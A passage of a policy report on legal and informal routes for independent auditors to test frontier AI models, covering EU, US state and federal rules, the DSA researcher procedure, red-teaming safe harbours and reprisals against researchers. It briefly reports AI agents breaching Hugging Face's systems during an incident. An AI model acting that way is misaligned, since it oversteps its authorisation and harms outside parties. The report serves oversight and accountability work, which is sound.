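The company has to publish its criteria for judging applications. It needs the evaluators' permission to read their questions and the model's answers, and it promises not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It generally can't delay their findings for more than 30 working days.

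These are better terms than many evaluators have had, and Tarn could apply for them. They also meet the test of published criteria, which few vetted-access schemes do. But the company still chooses the evaluators, and it can turn Tarn away if it already has "an adequate number". Tarn couldn't enforce the code in court as a contract. The AI Office can consider a signatory's failures when enforcing the Act, so a complaint to the Office is worth making, though Tarn can't control the outcome.

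### State laws in America

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Under SB 53, a developer must describe how it uses outside parties to assess those risks and, when it releases a model, state how far they were involved, but it doesn't have to give any particular evaluator access. Lawmakers in both states considered mandatory audits but left them out, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Only each state's attorney general can enforce its law.

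SB 53 doesn't give the public much information after an accident either. Goyal and colleagues point out that the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger mandatory reporting, because the law defines "critical safety incident" too narrowly.

In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws about auditors. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 requires a state agency to work out by 1 January 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier version of SB 813 that would have set up a new commission to publish safety standards. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), leaves out the commission and states that no developer has to hire an auditor.

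Registration would therefore give Tarn a credential but no access. SB 813 does offer developers one reason to hire an auditor voluntarily. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that met the standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which the law firm Latham & Watkins describes as the first American law to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits. The table compares it with the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill with two levels of scrutiny. Both apply to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations.

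| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, annual audit | FRONTIER Act, continuing assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI, over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI, over three years |
| Who may demand access | The auditor the developer hires | The auditor the developer hires | The licensed organisation the developer hires |
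| Access to what | "All materials reasonably necessary" | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | The same, without redactions |
| Deadline | Annual audits from 1 January 2028, but no time limit for giving access | "Timely" access, with the first audit due within a year of enactment | "Timely" access on request, with reports at least every six months |
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer | The developer | The developer, from a list of licence holders |
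| Maximum penalty | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million each | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| Who can sue | The state attorney general | Federal and participating state attorneys general | Federal and participating state attorneys general |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives the auditor a legal right to see documents. However, the auditor checks mainly whether the developer follows its own framework, so a developer could pass by carefully following a weak one. The law mentions "materials" but not staff, systems or the model. An auditor could argue that logs and test results are materials, but would find it harder to claim a right to interview engineers.

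The law penalises a developer for having no audit, but it doesn't list withholding a document from the auditor as an offence. An auditor could refuse to certify the results, and the attorney general could then argue that no proper audit had taken place. The developer can also require the auditor to read files on its premises without taking notes, which would seriously hamper an audit lasting months.

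A small provision in Illinois law should help evaluators, even those without a statutory role. Giving a third party a model mainly to evaluate it does not count as deploying it, so a developer can share an unreleased model for evaluation without first publishing the report that the law requires at release.

### The federal bill and the White House accord

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It went to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action in early September. On 25 November, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as a proposal. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

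The most useful part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) for auditors is its access rules. For the largest developers, security restrictions must be "narrowly tailored" to protect secrets, and the assessor must describe any significant limit on its access in its report. The assessor sends that report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't hold it back.

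The assessor would judge both whether the developer follows the safety measures and whether they are good enough. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could temporarily restrict the model. Tarn would still have no right of access under the bill, because a developer has to give access only to the organisation it hires.

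The bill would also override state laws on auditing. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The Illinois audit might therefore never take place, though a stronger federal one would replace it. Under the bill, a developer that refused access for 90 days could face penalties of up to $90 million for a single violation, compared with a limit of $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

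In the meantime, the White House has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an AI safety accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

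OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its embedded assessments, but an auditor can't use the accord to challenge a signatory's refusal.

### A right for researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closer to what independent auditors want, because researchers start the process and a public authority decides the outcome. Article 40 lets researchers apply for data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It covers an AI product only if the Commission has designated the product as one of these services, and it provides data about the service, not a model's weights.

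1. **Application.** The researcher applies through an online portal, setting out the question, the data needed, the funding and the plans for keeping the data secure.
2. **Vetting.** National authorities called Digital Services Coordinators check the application. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and promise to publish the results free of charge. The research must concern risks to society in the EU.
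3. **Request.** The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base, often Ireland, has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal request.
4. **Objection.** The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and only on two grounds. It can say that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing the data would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the coordinator decides within another 15 days.
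5. **Data.** The platform provides the data by the deadline and in the way the request specifies, for example in a secure online environment. The Commission can fine a platform that breaks the DSA up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

This procedure has been available only since 29 October 2025, so the authorities had until late February 2026 to decide the earliest applications. Researchers have more experience with a simpler right to publicly accessible data, such as posts and view counts, which they can request directly from the platform. Both universities and non-profit groups qualify.

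Platforms have often resisted these requests. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made their procedures burdensome and left researchers with partial or unreliable data. TikTok replied that the duty to share data conflicted with privacy law. In December 2025, two years after opening its investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

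Going to court isn't necessarily faster. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give the campaign group Democracy Reporting International data about the German election. X contested the order, and the election was over before the court heard the dispute.

These cases show that a legal right doesn't guarantee usable data. But the researchers could cite published rules, and a regulator could eventually impose a fine. An auditor has neither form of support when a laboratory ignores their email.

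A similar right for AI auditors would have to work much faster than the DSA procedure. If everyone used the full time allowed and the platform objected, a researcher would wait nearly five months to receive anything. A researcher who applied for access to GPT-5.5 on its release in April 2026 might have got it in September, just as OpenAI released Astra. The DSA procedure would suit long studies of a company's safety practices better than tests before a release.

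The eligibility rules would also need to change. A university group could qualify, but Tarn would not, because it is a commercial firm. Requiring free publication makes sense for a study of harm to the public, but it would be difficult for an auditor whose client, an insurer, wants a confidential report.

### Objections to a legal right

Laboratories mainly object that access exposes trade secrets and personal information. Goyal and colleagues note that even an API can let someone extract parts of a model's training data. The laws already take this into account. The Commission must assess an expert's security measures before appointing them, and Illinois allows strict controls on the auditor.

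Deciding who should set the controls is harder. If the developer sets them, as in Illinois, it can make the audit impractical by citing security. The FRONTIER Act's requirement to report limits on access is a better compromise, because the report will describe any excessive restrictions the developer imposes.

Another objection is that auditors may be incompetent or too lenient. A firm with little expertise could approve a dangerous model, and the public might trust the result because the law required the audit. Illinois is vulnerable to this because it requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but doesn't license them, and a developer can hire the same lenient firm every year as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

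California's new standards could help, but they may not arrive until the day the Illinois duty begins, and Illinois doesn't require auditors to meet them. Under the FRONTIER Act, an organisation would generally lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer and recommended a fix. That would discourage careless approvals, but it might also make good firms reluctant to take on the riskiest developers, which need them most.

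Small developers worry about the cost of audits. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, answered in a statement published by Rep. Obernolte's office that the bill covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". Cost estimates support him. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a basic audit costs up to $600,000, which is about 0.12% of revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold of $500 million.

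However, the bill's thresholds could include some new entrants. A newcomer that spent $1 billion on AI over three years would need an annual audit once its revenue over that period passed $50 million. Illinois would exempt the same company because of its low revenue. Three annual audits at $600,000 each would cost only 0.18% of the company's AI spending, but they would also take up engineers' time, which a small company can't easily spare.

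The EU's maximum fine could hurt a small company more than a large one, because the ceiling is never less than €15 million, which is several times the annual turnover of many start-ups. The Commission has to set fines in proportion to the breach, so a small company would probably pay far less, but it can't be sure of that in advance.

Mandatory audits may favour large audit firms, which can more easily afford licences, secure offices and lawyers. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting a licensed organisation subcontract specialised work, so Tarn could do part of an audit for a larger firm. But the larger firm would decide whether Tarn got the work, and Tarn would have to meet the same obligations on confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

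Conflict-of-interest rules can disadvantage the best specialists as well as large firms. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic would matter under the EU's rules, and so would METR's and Apollo's agreements with laboratories. A strict rule could leave the Commission with independent experts who have never worked with a frontier model's internals. The regulation treats past contracts as a factor to weigh, which is probably better than banning experts who have them.

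### What an unaffiliated auditor can demand today

If a laboratory refuses to let Tarn test an unreleased model, Tarn can't use any of these laws to make it change its mind.

Before release, Tarn's best option is commercial pressure from its client, the insurer, which can refuse to cover the laboratory unless Tarn gets access. This may be more persuasive than a letter citing the AI Act. Tarn can also ask to work for the Commission if there is an open call, but the Commission might never choose to evaluate that model.

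Tarn has more options after release. It can buy an ordinary account and test the model, subject to the laboratory's terms of service. If the laboratory has signed the EU's code, Tarn can apply for free access under the laboratory's published criteria, or complain to the AI Office if it has published none. Tarn can also compare its results with what the laboratory has published. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so Tarn can send evidence of such a statement to California's attorney general, who decides whether to act.

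A university group could also use the DSA to study an AI service that the Commission has designated. Tarn could support that work as a technical adviser, but it couldn't apply in its own name or use the data for its insurance client.

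## How do informal refusals and reprisals undermine access?

Tarn Assurance, the hypothetical auditor, has no legal right to test an unreleased model. Most of its remaining options end in a complaint about a company whose cooperation it will need again next year.

Fear of reprisal can deter complaints even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose a laboratory gives Tarn four days for a test that takes twenty. A complaint has a 40% chance of winning more time, which would be worth $50,000 to Tarn, so the expected gain is $20,000. Tarn also expects to earn $1.5 million over the next five years from work that depends on the laboratory's consent. If Tarn sees a 2% chance that a complaint would end the relationship, the expected loss is $30,000, and Tarn will keep quiet. The laboratory may never have thought of punishing anyone, but Tarn can't know that. Tarn would also bear all the risk of complaining,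 even though other evaluators would benefit from better terms.

An applicant who never receives a decision has nothing to appeal, because an appeal needs a date, a reason and a person who decided. If an EU institution ignores a request that it has a duty to act on, the applicant can formally call on it to act and, if it stays silent for two months, go to court. Few companies face a rule like this, so a laboratory that never replies has no refusal on record.

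People who speak up have often already lost their access. Windsurf's chief executive complained publicly after Anthropic cut the company's capacity, and makers of small AI assistants complained about Meta after it decided to bar them from WhatsApp. A small number of public complaints is therefore poor evidence that reprisals are rare, though it doesn't show that they are common. Windsurf and Cursor both kept or regained their access after complaining publicly, but they had the backing of large companies.

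Some of the cases below are better proven than others. An allegation is one side's claim, an admission is a fact conceded by the party it counts against, and a finding is the conclusion of a court, authority or independent investigator that has examined the evidence. One of the few findings is the European Commission's 2025 decision to fine X, partly for obstructing researchers, but that case concerned a social network rather than access to AI.

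### Silence, delay and tight limits

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers who apply to a laboratory's access programme without knowing anyone there may never hear back, and that others are rejected without reasons. Longpre and colleagues have a strong impression that knowing OpenAI staff improves an applicant's chances. Their evidence is informal conversation among themselves and colleagues, and they don't count the unanswered requests. They also suggest that companies may fall behind because they assign few people to these programmes. An applicant who hears nothing can't tell whether the request has been delayed or refused.

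The best-documented delay occurred during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI gave the researchers a fuller set of transcripts only on their last visit. Nobody has shown that OpenAI held them back on purpose.

Lower limits are harder to document. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) allege that many companies block requests and restrict their models to stop researchers from finding safety problems. This motive is difficult to prove because the same restrictions also stop criminals. The clearest case of a sudden cut in capacity affected Windsurf, a customer rather than an evaluator. No laboratory is publicly known to have lowered an evaluator's limits after a critical report.

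A short testing window can shrink further after the evaluator has accepted it, as SecureBio's did with GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio disclosed this without accusing OpenAI of bad faith. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power" and that evaluators can only decide which terms their dignity allows them to accept. He is a critic of OpenAI, but the testing times that evaluators have published support his view.

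Confidentiality terms can conceal these problems, because an evaluator that signs them may be unable to say how little access it received. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood came close to confirming this when they acknowledged that fear of discouraging other developers had influenced how they wrote their Hugging Face report, though they were describing their own caution and not a threat from OpenAI.

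### When a company closes a researcher's account

Reid Southen, a film concept artist, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, reported in early 2024 that the image generator Midjourney could produce near copies of film stills. They said the company banned Southen after he published his first results, kept his subscription fee, and banned him again when he returned with a new account. Longpre and colleagues, who include Southen, cite this work as evidence that companies have suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

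This is an allegation by the person affected. A company also has a fair reason to close a new account opened after a ban. But Midjourney could have avoided much of the suspicion by explaining the first ban.

Suspending one researcher's account can stop several projects, because researchers often need the same account for all of them. It also affects other researchers. Longpre and colleagues report that many wait to see what happens to the first person who tries something, then copy whatever went unpunished. Some choose milder problems to study or share their findings only with personal contacts, so companies learn about fewer flaws in their own products.

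### The 2024 review and what companies changed

Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, a promise that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. They based it on a review of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney. For each company, they asked how researchers could get access, what kinds of testing it promised not to punish, and whether it explained suspensions and allowed appeals.

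None of the seven offered comprehensive protection. Where protection existed, it mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as a way to break into someone else's account. It did not cover testing whether a model would help build a cyberweapon. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Such a promise gives researchers little to rely on, because the company judging their work may also want to punish them for it.

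Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who followed its rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would add a promise not to suspend or throttle their accounts. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

Some companies responded to the paper. OpenAI read an early draft and widened its legal protection to cover research on model vulnerabilities and some academic safety research. After the paper came out, Anthropic began paying for reports of "universal" jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many dangerous questions. Cohere already allowed stress testing, though without an explicit legal promise. Even so, Klyman and colleagues concluded in February 2025 that no major developer gave outside testers full protection.

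The companies' policies may have changed again since the review. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing that companies can adopt. It builds on HackerOne's earlier one for ordinary software. CyberScoop links it to the US Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research. HackerOne gains business if the standard spreads, and the standard protects only researchers testing the systems of companies that adopt it. Signatories to the EU's code of practice also promise not to retaliate against the evaluators they admit after a model's release.

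### Fear of losing the next contract

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC (2026) an auditor's worry when a report looks bad for the company: "Is my business going to dry up?" There is no publicly known case of a laboratory dropping an evaluator because of a harsh report. But such a case would be hard to recognise, because a laboratory doesn't have to explain why it did not offer a second contract.

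Money makes some evaluators less vulnerable to reprisals. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. It can operate for a while without a laboratory's goodwill, although it would still lose access to that laboratory's unreleased models. A commercial firm such as Tarn could lose both access and income.

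Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the work of Faculty's embedded evaluators, but it has recognised the problem and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

Buyers of chips may have similar fears. In 2024 Jonathan Ross, then head of the chip start-up Groq, said publicly that potential customers would deny having met him if Nvidia found out, because they feared slower deliveries of its chips. His account is second-hand, and he was competing with Nvidia for those customers, though he later joined the company. That September, the press reported that the Justice Department was looking into whether Nvidia penalised buyers that did not use its chips exclusively. Nvidia replied that it wins on merit and that customers can choose whatever suits them. The department has made no public finding on this.

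Evidence about the large clouds is thinner still. No major cloud customer is publicly known to have accused its provider of punishing a complaint. Smaller cloud companies have complained openly to the CMA about the market leaders, but they are competitors and don't rely on those leaders for next year's allocation.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

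The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. On 1 September a news site reported that Astra used a technique that made it stronger but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in several employees and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff saw that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, who had worked on the investigation. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

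Balesni and Korbak say that their contact with outside evaluators cost them their jobs. Wang's account is different.

| Point in dispute | What the researchers say | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| Reason given | Balesni spoke "too much" to outside safety groups; Korbak communicated with METR in the wrong way; Wang opened an executive's email | All three broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once and not only in work with an outside evaluator |
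| Use of Signal | Disappearing messages are normal security practice | OpenAI had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
| Company secrets | They never gave any to an outsider | They mishandled sensitive information, but OpenAI has not described it publicly |
| Written explanation | They received none | It generally keeps individual employment matters private |
| Safety advocacy | Korbak believes it was the real reason | It has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns |

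The quoted reasons are the researchers' account of what OpenAI told them, as reported in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said in its first statement that the violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Both sides therefore agree that dealings with an evaluator were part of the case, but they disagree about whether the researchers did anything wrong in those dealings and whether OpenAI had another motive.

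Some facts favour OpenAI. The leak inquiry followed a real news report about a closely guarded design, and OpenAI also questioned other employees. Wang had signed a petition asking the US government to slow the development of the most advanced AI, but so had 1,385 other people, by her count in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (thezvi), so signing it can't by itself explain the dismissals. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the case to pull away from METR, but six weeks later it signed a new agreement with METR, narrower than the one METR had proposed.

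Other facts favour the researchers. Korbak points out in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that his job included talking to METR. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and the researchers' open letter, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang says she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access to the executive's inbox, opened the email by mistake, and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the access itself was not the problem, but did not say what was.

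In its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI mentions a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter" but doesn't describe it. The company may have good legal reasons to say no more, but outsiders can't check the claim, and no court or authority has made a public finding on either version.

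In a similar earlier case, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputed the allegation, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

The dismissals may affect audits whichever side is right. Korbak says that former colleagues are afraid to talk to outsiders, and Balesni says that they worry about searches of their personal phones. Both accounts are second-hand and come from people in dispute with the company. Still, an employee who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal has reason to avoid talking to any outsider, including auditors. Korbak wants companies to publish clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would also help OpenAI, since employees would know what they must not share.

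*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared and with whom, whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns, and whether it would promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November. Members of Congress can't compel an answer with a letter like this, and their description of the three as "apparent whistleblowers" is an opinion, not a finding.

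### Subpoenas and threats to sue

In 2025 OpenAI used Elon Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring plan to subpoena documents from non-profits that had criticised the plan. That October, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported that more organisations had received subpoenas than people had realised. Press reports put the number at seven or more.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the small policy group Encode, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages about SB 53, the California AI safety bill that Encode supported and that later became law. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding the groups it had subpoenaed and whether they were coordinating with Elon Musk, since Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side in his lawsuit against the company. Encode said it had no funding from Musk.

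OpenAI admits sending the subpoenas and gives a lawful reason for them. Any intent to intimidate its critics is only alleged. The question about funding was reasonable for some recipients, such as the Future of Life Institute, which took $10 million from Musk in 2015. It is harder to see why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state bill to find out who paid Encode. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great, and acknowledged that saying so might risk his career.

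Most of the subpoena recipients campaign on policy and don't test models. But a small evaluator could see that criticism might lead to a subpoena, which takes lawyers and weeks of work to answer even for an organisation with nothing to hide.

OpenAI has also described testing as hacking. The New York Times sued it in December 2023, partly over answers that reproduced the newspaper's articles. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to get those answers, Klyman and colleagues note. No laboratory is publicly known to have sued a safety researcher for testing its model, but the risk comes from laws on computer misuse and copyright protection, which companies have used against security researchers.

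The closest precedent comes from social media. At New York University, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy ran a browser extension that volunteers installed to send them the political adverts they saw on Facebook. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that they stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off data they used for other projects, including work on vaccine misinformation. Edelson said Facebook disabled the accounts hours after she told the company they were studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol.

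Facebook said that the extension collected data about people who had not agreed to it, and that its privacy settlement with the FTC required it to act. Facebook soon conceded that the settlement had not required it to close the accounts. An FTC official noted the concession in a letter to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and added that the settlement didn't prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The concession undermined Facebook's legal excuse, but it didn't prove that Facebook wanted to stop the research on the Capitol attack.

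### Which remedies would catch which refusals?

The table rates how well five proposals would counter each form of refusal or pressure. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has tried most of these remedies on laboratories.

| Form | Safe harbour | Written reasons and a deadline | Ban on retaliation | Intermediary that grants access | Public log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
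| Delay | No | In part | No | In part | Yes |
| Lower limits | In part | In part | If they follow a complaint | In part | If it records limits |
| Short testing window | No | In part | No | If it sets a minimum | Yes |
| Confidentiality terms | No | No | No | With standard terms | If it includes the terms |
| Account suspension | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |
| No further contract | No | In part | Rarely | If it assigns the work | In part |
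| Pressure on staff | No | In part | Yes | No | No |
| Legal threats | Against testers | No | In part | No | No |

A safe harbour protects people who already have an account, so it does nothing for an applicant who never gets a reply. It would not have stopped OpenAI's subpoenas either, because those were not about testing. Its main difficulty is telling researchers from impostors. Klyman and colleagues would protect only people who follow the law and the company's rules for reporting flaws, and would judge compliance afterwards. That works for lawsuits, which are slow, but less well for accounts, because a criminal with protected access can do harm before anyone reviews the case. Klyman and colleagues therefore accept that companies may need to vet some researchers in advance. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours that also depend on auditors following best practice, so that a careless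 auditor remains liable.

If a laboratory had to give written reasons within 20 working days, and a failure to answer counted as a refusal without reasons, an ignored applicant would at least have a decision to appeal. A company could still send Quillon, the invented start-up that waited four months for a higher usage limit, its vague email about "capacity" on the nineteenth day. The reasons should therefore name the criterion the applicant failed and the evidence for that finding. A list of permitted grounds, like the two that a platform can raise under the Digital Services Act, would make evasion harder still.

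Full reasons for a refusal could show a developer suspected of distillation which pattern in its requests to disguise. The laboratory could give those details to an independent reviewer and only a summary to the applicant. A written explanation would have helped in the OpenAI dispute, since Korbak could have answered a specific charge.

SB 53 bans some retaliation in California, but only against employees whose work involves serious safety risks, and only when they report to public authorities or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't clearly protect an employee who talks to an outside evaluator such as METR. EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act and protects suppliers' staff as well as employees. Once a whistleblower shows that they reported a breach and then suffered harm, the company has to prove that it acted for another reason. This helps whistleblowers because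 the company holds most of the evidence.

A ban on reprisals works best when there is a clear event to examine, such as a dismissal, a closed account or a contract cancelled the week after a complaint. Even a strong ban is hard to apply when a laboratory gives Tarn's work to another firm the next year. The laboratory can point to price, skills or a change of plan, and any of these might be true.

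Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted universities or non-profits decide which researchers get protected accounts. Refusals would then come from a body with no product to defend, rather than from the company being studied. Such an intermediary could also collect complaints and raise them without naming the researchers, which would reduce the risk that keeps Tarn quiet. Anonymity would be limited, though, because the field has only a few dozen organisations and the details of a test can identify the tester.

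The intermediary could become another gatekeeper. Universities that receive compute or research money from laboratories also risk losing that support, and a small committee may favour people it knows. The intermediary would also need funding, staff with security training and its own deadline. If it only forwarded applications, it would add another queue. It would help more if it could choose the evaluator and pay them from a common fund, as Anthropic's remarks about pooled money might allow, because a critical report would then no longer threaten the evaluator's next contract.

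A public log could list each request, its date, the kind of access requested, the answer and the time taken. It would show patterns that no single applicant can see, though it wouldn't force a laboratory to grant anything. Quillon, for example, would discover that two similar firms got their increase within a week. SecureBio's disclosure gave outsiders similar information about one testing window, letting them compare four days with the five that OpenAI had promised.

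A log kept by the laboratory would probably leave out the requests it ignored, which are the ones that most need recording. Applicants should therefore submit requests through a shared portal that dates them automatically. Some applicants will not want competitors to know what they are building or which model they suspect of a fault, so the public version of the log could replace names with categories such as "rival developer" or "university group". The laboratory could still settle sensitive requests by telephone before anyone enters them in the portal, and an applicant who wants to be invited back may well agree to that.
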